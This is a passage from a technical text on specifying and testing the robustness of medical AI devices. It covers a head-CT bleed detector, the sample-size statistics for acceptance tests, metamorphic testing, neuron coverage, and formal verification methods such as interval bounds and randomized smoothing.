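In 2022, Hu and colleagues based their ranges on human performance. They argued that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They considered earlier robustness checks too narrow because most covered only changes that people can barely see. Their measure of visual change, Δ_v, is 0 when a change is invisible or improves the image, and otherwise 1 minus a standard score of how much visual information survives.

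About 2,000 people saw pictures for 0.2 seconds each and said whether each one showed a car. The experiment covered eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each and five answers per picture, or 80,000 answers. Hu and colleagues looked for the amount of change, Δ_v, at which people did significantly worse. With artificial frost, accuracy did not drop significantly until Δ_v reached 0.84. With changes in contrast, it did not drop significantly until 0.77, but people's answers stopped being consistent at 0.28.

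None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence. The requirements allowed no loss, so even a model with no true loss would pass only about one time in twenty, and a model could fail with only a small loss. Under random noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.5 points. It failed, but it would easily have met a tolerance of 3 points. Some of the other models had substantial losses, up to about 8 points.

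Setting limits from human performance carries over to medicine only in part. The limits depend on the type of image (for frost, the limit fell to 0.61 on a set of low-resolution pictures), so head CT would need its own experiment with radiologists. At three minutes per scan, 5,000 readings for a single transformation would take 250 hours. Radiologists also disagree about difficult scans, as Lun and colleagues found, so the limit would depend on who took part. Human performance is still useful for checking a range that comes from other sources. If radiologists can read scans at a certain dose, the manufacturer needs a good reason to leave that dose out of the range. If they can't, the device should show "Cannot assess" rather than leave the scan unflagged.

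### Specifications for biomedical foundation models

Choosing variations is harder for a foundation model, a large model that people can use for many tasks. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 such models in biomedicine and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Only 9.8% of the models were tested on data from external sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

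Xian and colleagues propose a separate *robustness specification* for each task. The specification lists the situations that matter most in practice, and developers turn each one into a few quantitative tests. The paper gives two examples, a chatbot for non-prescription medicines and an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans.

| | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Up to 12 turns of conversation | Up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images |
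| Normal variety | Major companies' products, drug combinations, dose limits, interactions, patient history, stock | Scanners from the four largest makers, different scan types, contrast and resolution, major organs |
| Medical knowledge | Specialised vocabulary | Specialised vocabulary, positions of organs, order in which signs of disease appear |
| Imperfect input | Missing patient information, typing errors, rephrased questions | Common imaging artefacts, typing errors, rephrased questions |
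| Outside its purpose | Prescription drugs, non-existent drugs, unrelated requests | Images other than MRI, unrelated requests |

These lists are much closer to hospital life than a distance ε. A pharmacist reading the chatbot's list could notice a missing item, such as questions in another language. But the items are only topics for requirements. Each specification says that developers have "extensively tested" the system in these situations, but gives no measure of performance and no limit on how far it may fall.

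One item for the MRI assistant reads: "Common imaging artifacts (may refuse the task if image quality is too low)". A tester would have to guess which artefacts count, how strong they are, what a good report is and when refusal is acceptable. A testable version for one artefact, with invented numbers, could be:

> On brain MRI scans with simulated head rotations of 1° to 5° during the scan, the share of reference findings missing from the draft report shall be at most 3 percentage points higher than on the same scans without movement. This limit applies to scans that at least two of three radiologists judge readable. The assistant shall refuse at most 5% of these scans and at least 95% of the scans that all three judge unreadable. A refused readable scan counts as missing all its findings.

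Without the limits on refusal, the assistant could meet the requirement by refusing every difficult scan. The team would write similar requirements for metal artefacts and other common problems. Another requirement must limit invented findings, the counterpart of false flags.

Xian and colleagues want specifications to have the support of the research community. This support would make it harder for a manufacturer to leave an awkward situation out of a specification. The community may find it easier to agree on a list of situations than on the tolerances, which depend on harm and differ between devices.

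### Checking that a robustness claim is complete

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) take the perspective of an auditor who has to judge robustness claims. A *meta-requirement* is a requirement on the method of auditing, so it applies to many kinds of system. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 meta-requirements from them. A survey of 128 practitioners led them to add one more, about components from outside suppliers.

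The item on scope is the most useful for writing a robustness requirement. The audit should define the claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances, the ways the system can fail, the setting and the assumptions, and it should justify anything left out. That justification is easy to neglect, but without it, a list of tested variations does not show whether the team left out metal implants for a reason or never considered them. Under other items, the data should cover the relevant patients and conditions, and the audit should compare robustness between subgroups.

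Two of the items seem to conflict. One is to use standard metrics so that people can compare results, and the other is to fit disturbances, thresholds and tests to the field of use. Several practitioners raised this concern. It would be sensible to standardise the form of the requirement and the definition of each metric, and have each manufacturer justify its own ranges and tolerances. The manufacturers of two bleeding detectors could then report loss of sensitivity in the same way, even if one detector is for emergency departments and the other for stroke clinics.

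The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.20% of their ratings, and 41 of the 43 items reached the study's highest level of support, which shows that people object to little on the list. The ratings are weaker evidence that the items improve audits, because it is easy to agree that auditors should check data quality, and the survey did not make anyone choose between items. More than half of the respondents (57%) were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the meta-requirements in a real audit. They are best used as a checklist for finding gaps, since they don't need to be perfect for that.

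### The requirement for the example device

The example device can now have a general requirement for changes that a tester can apply to existing scans:

> For each variation in the table, at every setting within its range, the device's sensitivity shall be at most 0.05 below its sensitivity on the same scans without the variation. The device's answer shall change in at most 2% of cases. The manufacturer shall show both with 95% confidence.

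| Variation | Range | Basis for the range | Share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a lower dose | Up to 30% below the usual dose | Dose records | 10% |
| Thicker slices | 1 to 5 mm | Scanner settings | 10% |
| Head tilt | Up to 15° to either side | Measurements on past scans | 5% |
| Head off centre | Up to 20 mm | Measurements on past scans | 5% |
| Lower dose with thicker slices | Both ranges together | Dose records and scanner settings | 5% |

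The limit of 0.05 comes from the harm calculation for the new scanner and replaces the 3-point limit in the earlier noise requirement. Applying it to several variations allows more total harm than applying it to one. If no scan falls under two rows, the table covers 35% of scans. A hospital with 500 bleeds a year could then have up to 8.75 extra missed flags a year and, if 4% of missed flags lead to harm, 0.35 extra harms. The team has to accept that total or tighten some of the limits.

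The device needs both limits. In a set of 2,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, a device that normally flags 95 of those 100 could change its output on 40 scans and still meet the 2% limit. If all 40 changes were lost flags on scans with a bleed, its sensitivity would fall from 0.95 to 0.55. The 0.05 limit on the fall in sensitivity rules this out. On its own, however, that limit would allow the device to flag every scan without a bleed, so the 2% limit is needed to keep new false flags to at most 40.

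The 2% limit on changed answers applies to the ordinary mix of patients, in which 5% of scans show a bleed. Test sets often contain many more bleeds, and if half the test scans show one, a permitted drop of 0.05 in sensitivity already changes 2.5% of all answers. The tester therefore has to weight the results to match the ordinary mix. A change from "flag" or "no flag" to "Cannot assess" counts as a changed answer and, if the scan shows a bleed, also as a missed flag.

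Other variations need other forms of requirement. Hospitals can't ethically scan patients twice just to compare scanners, so the team can't check whether the model gives the same answer on both scans. Instead, it sets a minimum sensitivity of 0.90 for every scanner type. Scans with missing slices must produce "Cannot assess". The team leaves out scans taken after brain surgery because the intended use excludes them. It also leaves out deliberate tampering because it assumes that the hospital controls access to its image archive. The team should record that assumption next to the requirement, since a hospital that receives scans over the internet from other clinics may not meet it.

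## Testing a model against a robustness requirement

A robustness test runs one model with and without a stated variation and compares the loss of performance with a limit that the team set beforehand. For the example device, one row of the requirement covers slices up to 5 mm thick. A test of that row could go as follows:

1. The team fixes the criterion. The upper confidence limit *U* must be at most 0.05 for the loss of sensitivity and at most 0.02 for the share of changed answers. The test plan also lists the thicknesses to try, the number of scans and the statistical method.
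2. The team selects 300 scans with a bleed and 1,000 without. Each has 1 mm slices and comes from a different patient, none of whose scans played any part in training or tuning.
3. A program averages neighbouring slices to make versions with 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm slices.
4. The frozen model, meaning the exact version and threshold that the manufacturer intends to sell, processes every version of every scan.
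5. A statistician counts the changed answers at each thickness and calculates both values of *U*.
6. The device passes this row only if it meets both limits at all four thicknesses.

The requirement covers every thickness up to 5 mm, but the test covers only four of them. If the loss jumps between 3 and 4 mm, the team should test more thicknesses in that range.

The tester also has to add the variation at the stage where it would occur in real use. Suppose the device shrinks each slice by averaging blocks of four points before passing it to the model. If the noise at each point is independent, averaging halves it, so a tester who adds noise after this step gives the model twice as much noise as real low-dose scans would. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a study of wrist fractures on X-rays, cropped and resized every image before adding noise or blur. It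 therefore cautions that its robustness results should be interpreted only within that pipeline.

Model testing is one of several levels of testing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists tests of the dataset, the model, software units, their integration and the whole system, as well as acceptance tests. Even if a model passes every row of the table, a fault elsewhere in the software can stop its flags from reaching the radiologist's list.

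### How many scans a test needs

Start with the simplest result, in which no answer changes. If the true share of changed answers is *p*, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a rate below 2% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is 0.02. That takes 149 scans, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. A useful shortcut is that the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Each change that does occur raises the number of scans needed:

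| Changed answers | Scans needed to support a rate below 2% | Scans needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 |

With the smallest test, a manufacturer's model can easily fail even if it meets the requirement. A model that changes 1% of its answers is well within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 149 scans with no changes permitted. With 1,000 scans and up to 12 permitted changes, its chance rises to about 79%. A model that exceeds the 2% limit has less than a 5% chance of passing either test.

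An ordinary sample of 149 scans would contain only seven or eight bleeds, which is far too few for measuring sensitivity. This is why the test above uses 300. Suppose that thicker slices remove the flag from nine of these bleeds and add it to three that the model had missed. Sensitivity falls from 285/300 to 279/300, or from 0.95 to 0.93. With *L* losses and *G* gains among *n* bleeds, the upper limit is approximately

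*U* = (*L* − *G*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*) / *n*

With nine losses and three gains in 300 bleeds, the observed loss is 0.02 and *U* is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.039, so the device meets the limit of 0.05. With three losses and one gain in 100 bleeds, the observed loss is also 0.02, but *U* is about 0.053, so the device fails.

This formula is unreliable when there are few changes. With no changes, it gives *U* = 0, even for a test on only ten scans. The score interval for paired proportions is more reliable for small counts. It gives 0.042 and 0.064 for the two examples, so the verdicts stay the same. The team should choose the method in advance, because a borderline device could pass under one method and fail under the other.

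Using the same scans twice makes the test much more efficient. If the 0.95 and the 0.93 had come from two separate groups of 300 patients, *U* would have been about 0.052 and the device would have failed. Tests that compare scanners on different patients usually lack this advantage.

To check the limit on changed answers, the tester weights the results to match the ordinary mix of scans, in which 5% show bleeds. Twelve of the 300 answers on bleeds changed (4%). If ten of the 1,000 answers on the other scans also changed (1%), the weighted share is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0115. Its upper limit is about 0.017, so the device passes.

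Treating "no significant difference" as proof of robustness is a common mistake, because a small test can miss a large loss. *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas* tested a model on MRI scans with added noise and rotations of up to 15°. It found no significant difference from the original performance (*p* = 0.90) and concluded that the model was robust. The device with three losses and one gain in 100 bleeds also shows no significant difference (*p* = 0.63), yet it fails the requirement. With 90 losses and 30 gains in 3,000 bleeds, the difference is highly significant, but the device passes because *U* is only 0.026.

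The number of bleeds to collect depends on how close the model is to the limit. If the true loss is 2 points and 4% of the answers on bleeds change, about 270 bleeds give an 80% chance of passing. If the true loss is 4 points and 5% of the answers change, the same chance takes about 3,000 bleeds. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to improve such a model than to prove that it falls just within the limit.

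### Repeated scans and repeated tests

These calculations assume independent cases. Three scans of one patient are not independent, because the model will often make the same mistake on all of them. If each patient contributes *m* scans and the results within a patient have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose the 300 bleeds came from 100 patients with three scans each, and ρ is 0.9. The factor is 2.8, so the 300 scans give about as much information as 107 independent ones. *U* rises from 0.039 to 0.052, and the device fails the requirement. Using one scan per patient avoids the problem.

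A large set of test images can come from only a few cases. *UWarp* (2025) compared a breast-cancer model's predictions on 25,000 small image patches, but these came from 50 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, with 100 patches per scan. Simulated copies add even less information about how a model performs across patients, because a thousand noise patterns applied to one scan still test the model only on that scan.

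Related images can also leak from the training set into the test set. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* removed identical files but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices from one patient could have been in both sets. The model made no errors in the internal test, and the study advises particular caution about that result.

Suppose the device must pass 20 tests, one for each of four settings in each of five rows. If it exceeds the limit in any one of them, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing all 20, so the team doesn't need a stricter confidence level. But a device that meets every limit can still fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it will pass all 20 only 12% of the time, which is another reason to use larger tests.

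The confidence level does need adjusting if the manufacturer can choose among results. If it wants to advertise whichever of the 20 variations the device passed, a standard correction divides the 5% error by 20. In the test with nine losses and three gains, *U* then rises from 0.039 to 0.052. Retraining after a failure creates a similar problem. If five versions all have a true loss exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh scans, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the old scans is worse, because the team has by then adapted the model to them.

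*TestifAI* (2026) defines a robustness score as the share of inputs on which a model stays correct under a change, then averages the scores over a suite of changes. This average may help developers compare versions of a model, but it can hide a large drop in performance under one change, just as an average over all head tilts can.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for a scan may still know how two answers should relate. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester changes a source input to make a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks the relation between the outputs. For example, mirroring a head scan must not change the flag. To support the version of this rule that allows exceptions on 1% of scans, a tester needs 299 unlabelled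 scans whose flags all stay the same after mirroring.

Relations can also require something other than equal outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes a type in which the follow-up output should be a subset of the source output. For example, a program that marks individual bleeds should not mark new ones when a tester removes slices from the end of a scan.

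A device that flags everything would pass any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same after an edit. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore pairs edits that must not change the answer with edits that must change it. For head CT, a tester could digitally replace a bleed with normal brain and require that the device no longer flag the scan.

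Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, applied the method to models that predict risk from patient records. They drew up 12 relations for intensive care, such as "a higher lactate level must not lower the predicted risk of death", and tried five simpler ones on three heart-disease models. They trained these models on a public dataset of 303 patients and tested them on 61 of those patients. The models ranked patients well, scoring from 0.849 to 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in 77% to 87% of cases, the predicted risk failed to behave as required when they increased ST depression, a change in the heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply.

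These violations may come from reversed labels, a simpler cause than poor medical reasoning. Wu and colleagues report disease in 54.5% of patients, but the figure in the original data is about 46%. Their figure matches a widely used copy of the data in which the labels are reversed. If they used that copy, the models learned to predict health, so a score that fell as ST depression rose was correct, and the metamorphic tests exposed a real mistake in the data. Measures of ranking can't reveal this mistake, because reversing every label in both training and testing leaves the ranking just as good.

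The study's other experiment is less convincing. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure value, a fault that a simple range check would have caught, and retrained the models. Ranking barely changed, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell from 31–67% to zero. The rate fell because a filter rejected all 61 cases as physically impossible, so no metamorphic test took place.

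For devices that produce free text, failed metamorphic tests need manual review. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 of these tests on three language models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrased question must get the same answer". On average, 18% failed. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, for example because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. A team that counted every failure against an acceptance criterion could reject a good device, so the test plan should specify who reviews failures and by what rules.

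### Simulated changes and real equipment

Simulation holds everything constant except the chosen variation, but the simulated change may not resemble the real one. The wrist-fracture study acknowledges that changing individual pixels in images from a single institution may not reflect the variety of real X-rays, which can also have motion blur or partly hidden bones.

Pathologists can scan one glass slide on several machines without harming anybody. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 regions of tissue, each scanned on five machines, so any change in a model's answer for the same region comes from the scanner. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) used this design to test three models on patients from the Middle East. Laboratory staff scanned the same slides on three devices, and the researchers compared the cancer grades that each model assigned.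 They measured consistency between scanners, rather than accuracy, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Average agreement ranged from 0.905 to 0.956 across the three models, and most of the remaining differences were a single grade.

The choice of scanners matters as much as their number. UWarp found that one manufacturer's scanner agreed less well with the other four. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) trained models to give consistent results across scanners and tested them on six types. Training with three types improved consistency across the six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. Adding two similar scanners from one manufacturer helped little. Two similar scanners in a test set are probably also weaker evidence of robustness than two different ones.

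Hospitals can't repeat CT scans on patients just for a test. *Impact of CT dose on AI performance* describes how Meyer and colleagues instead used a scanner with two X-ray tubes. They ran the tubes at different currents and combined the data in varying proportions, which gave images at seven dose levels, from 25% to 100% of the usual dose, with the patient in exactly the same position. Only 11% of the image measurements they studied stayed consistent across all the dose and processing settings. This shows how much a change of settings can alter a model's input, though it doesn't mean that a diagnosis based on those measurements would change. Teams can also scan a phantom, an artificial body part, as often as they like, but phantoms lack the variety of real patients.

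Data from new hospitals provide the most realistic test of a model, but the results are the hardest to interpret because patients, scanners and working habits all change together. *Deep learning–based automatic measurement of spinal alignment and implant detection* tested a model for spinal X-rays on an American cohort from outside its development data. At the reviewers' request, the researchers added three more datasets and a set of simulated image changes. Two of these datasets were public collections that lacked information about the scanner's manufacturer or pixel size. If a model does badly on such data, nobody can tell whether the equipment was responsible.

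External tests also need many cases. Suppose the requirement is at least 0.90 sensitivity on every scanner type, and a model's true sensitivity is 0.95. The test then needs about 180 bleeds per type for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, that takes about 3,600 scans per type.

Whether simulation can replace such data depends on whether the team wants to rank models or measure how much performance each one loses. Two studies of street scenes compared results under simulated and real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that models which did better in simulated bad weather and lighting generally also did better in real bad weather and lighting. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that simulated snow predicted performance in real bad conditions well, but simulated fog and brightness predicted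 it only weakly. Its conclusion that researchers don't need to collect real images seems too strong for a medical device. A correlation shows that simulation ranks models in roughly the right order, but a requirement limits the size of the loss. A model could lose 2 points in simulation and 10 in reality without changing that order.

*Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* reviewed models that remove artefacts from brain scans. Among studies that used both simulated and real artefacts, the corrected images were generally further from the clean reference when the artefacts were real, so the simulated tests overstated how well the models worked. However, few studies allowed this comparison, and two had better results on real scans on a second measure of image quality, perhaps because of how they chose their clean references. The evidence also concerns image quality, not diagnosis.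 It supports using simulation to find a model's weak points and reject bad versions early, then using real scans to confirm how much performance is lost.

### Measuring how thorough the tests are

Because code coverage reveals little about a neural network, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage* instead. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in the network, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold *t*:

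neuron coverage = (neurons with output above *t* for some test) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at *t* = 0 and 17% at *t* = 0.75. This may help explain why published figures look contradictory. DeepXplore found that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all neurons. The 2019 paper also found faults that remained after coverage reached 100%.

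Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage makes tests better. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks using methods that alter images to fool a model, to which they added a term that rewarded higher coverage. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes similar evidence from Yan and colleagues, whose models did not improve in step with coverage when retrained on coverage-guided tests.

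Some later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Surprise coverage* compares the network's response to a test with its responses to the training data. *Neural Coverage* (NLC), from 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that NLC breaks a basic rule of coverage, that adding tests should never lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite is at least as thorough. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

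Kim and colleagues also defend the general idea of coverage against part of the criticism. Most studies, including the one from 2020, count only deliberately misleading images as faults. A thorough test suite should consist mainly of ordinary cases, so it may find few such faults and still be useful. This is a fair point, but neuron coverage still lacks good evidence in its favour. A manufacturer has no basis for an acceptance criterion such as "90% of neurons", because nobody has shown what that would mean for patients.

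The alternative is to measure how well the tests cover the possible inputs. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that measures tied to a network's structure take a lot of work when developers keep retraining it, and recommend adding measures that don't depend on the structure. Kim and colleagues describe one such measure. A second neural network compresses each image into a few features, and the measure counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. This count correlated strongly with fault detection. However, features learned from existing scans may not represent images from a different scanner.

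For a medical device, the team can instead use a list of attributes from the operating domain, as Mattioli and colleagues propose for datasets. Suppose the list contains scanner maker, slice thickness, dose, age and bleed size, with four values each. There are 1,024 combinations of all five attributes (4⁵), but only 160 pairs of values from different attributes, and 16 well-chosen scans can include every pair. Covering a pair only means that the team has tried it, and one scan cannot establish sensitivity. The pairs that matter most for safety therefore need their own requirements and enough bleeds to test them.

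### Failures too rare to test for

Even a perfect sample can't support claims about very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for systems such as flight controls, where the permitted probability of failure might be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

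Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to 1.3 years. A head-CT program seems to qualify, since each patient needs only one answer and a computer can process stored scans day and night. But the tester also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than running the program.

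For the example device, suppose the team wants to show that a certain dangerous error affects fewer than one scan in 100,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 independent scans without that error. If a radiologist spends three minutes on each, checking them takes 15,000 hours. One hospital with 10,000 scans a year would need 30 years to supply them. Five hundred such hospitals could supply them in about three weeks, but only if they shared their scans, and the result would still apply only to patients and equipment like theirs.

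Testing two models separately establishes their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. If each misses 5% of bleeds and the device flags a scan when either model does, independence would give a combined miss rate of 0.25%. Butler and Finelli regard that assumption as the weak point. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two models trained on the same scans are also likely to miss the same bleeds, such as faint ones that the labelling radiologists missed. The team can check a joint miss rate of 0.25% directly with about 1,200 bleeds, but it can't directly check a rate of one in a billion.

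Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. One was to accept a requirement low enough to verify by testing, and the other was to stop relying on experiments to quantify reliability. A triage device can use the first option because a radiologist still reads every scan. A device that sends patients home without a radiologist's reading lacks that safeguard, so its maker would need another kind of evidence, such as a proof that covers every input in a defined set.

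## Proving that a model meets a robustness requirement

To prove that a model meets a requirement, the team first writes a *proof obligation*. If *f* is the model, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs, the obligation is:

For every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

For the example device, *X* might contain every version of one scan in which no brightness value differs from the original by more than 1 HU. *Y* would contain every score that reaches the flagging threshold. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that programs called *verifiers* usually search for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. If a verifier finds one, the requirement is false. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the requirement. If it runs out of time before doing either, the result is inconclusive.

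### Interval bounds on a small model

Many neural networks are built from a unit called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a tiny model with two of them:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, *x*₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and the requirement is *y* ≥ 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

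| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) | 0 | 0.3 |
| *y* | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.0 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |

The interval method proves only that *y* is at least 0.0, so the requirement stays unproved even though it is true. The real minimum is 0.2, which occurs when *x*₂ is 0.4. In that case *x*₁ cancels, and *y* = (*x*₁ − 0.4) − (*x*₁ − 0.6) = 0.2 for every permitted *x*₁. The method does not account for this because it bounds the two terms separately, using 0.7 for *x*₁ in the first and 0.9 in the second.

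Splitting the input set solves the problem. If a verifier cuts the range of *x*₁ into slices of width *w*, the lower bound in each slice is at least 0.2 − *w*. Two slices give exactly 0.1, which is enough in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can turn that into 0.0999…. Four slices are safer because they give at least 0.15. Cutting the range of *x*₂ in half doesn't help, because the half from 0.3 to 0.4 still gives 0.0.

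Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the model twice. But the bounds tend to get looser with every layer, and splitting the input ranges takes far more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the ranges of just 20 brightness values gives over a million pieces, and a CT slice has 262,144 values.

### Tighter bounds and exact search

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the small model, *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The input *z* to the second lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and over that range ReLU(*z*) never exceeds the straight line 0.75*z* + 0.075. Therefore:

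*y* ≥ (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.75(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 0.075 = 0.25*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 0.675

The right-hand side is lowest at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.15. This proves *y* ≥ 0.1 without splitting, but it can't prove *y* ≥ 0.18, which is also true.

Exact search removes the remaining uncertainty by checking each state of the second ReLU separately. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1, *y* equals 1 − 2*x*₂, which is never below 0.2. If the sum is less than 1, *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which stays above 0.4. The minimum of *y* is therefore exactly 0.2. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact solutions are possible when the model and the conditions on its inputs and outputs are piecewise linear, as they are here.

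Exact search can be slow because a network with *n* undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. *Branch and bound* reduces the work by calculating bounds for each case and splitting only the cases that the bounds don't settle. Some networks are still very hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode a logic problem called 3-SAT. A verifier that could handle every network in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

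### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyze the inside of the network, so it works with any model. The device makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. Suppose the model would flag a share *p* of all such noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. If someone changes the original scan by a Euclidean distance *r*, that share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

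*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The guarantee is statistical because the device estimates *p* from a limited number of copies. If the model flags all 10,000 copies, *p* is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, *R* rises only to about 3.8σ.

This is much too small for the example device's noise requirement. With σ at 20 HU and 10,000 copies, *R* is 64 HU for a slice, while the extra noise from a 30% lower dose has a length of about 1,700 HU. Covering it would take a σ of over 500 HU, which would hide a bleed that is 30 HU brighter than the brain. The guarantee also applies only to the voting version, so the manufacturer would have to sell that version, run the model many times for each patient and measure sensitivity again.

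### ISO/IEC 24029-2

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out a method for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The developer describes the system and the requirement mathematically, then applies a formal method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The standard covers four kinds of property. *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, such as keeping the flag on a noisy scan. *Sensitivity* is how much the output varies when the inputs change, so a requirement might limit how much a glucose prediction can change. *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. *Reachability* is whether a system that acts on its surroundings can get into a certain state.

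A stability criterion must define the inputs, the outputs and the expected property. The property must hold throughout the stated domain, not only for a set of examples. The criterion also relies on knowing the expected output beforehand.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes local from global robustness. A local proof covers variations of one sample and doesn't extend to others. Suppose a team proves that, for 291 of 300 scans with a bleed, the model still flags the scan after any of the small changes in the set. The team can only estimate that the same would hold for 97% of future patients' scans with a bleed, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 95%.

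A global proof covers every permitted input, but the developer must specify which inputs are permitted. This is difficult for images, because the brightness of a single pixel means little by itself. It is easier when the inputs are quantities such as an aircraft's speed or a patient's blood glucose.

### The University of Virginia glucose predictor

In the 2022 study at the University of Virginia, Bagheri and colleagues attempted proofs of this kind for an artificial pancreas, in which a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm chooses the insulin dose. They organised their evidence as an assurance case, which divides the claim that the controller is safe into two parts. The first is that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the second is that the prediction component is safe. They developed the argument for the prediction component but left the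 part about deployment for later work.

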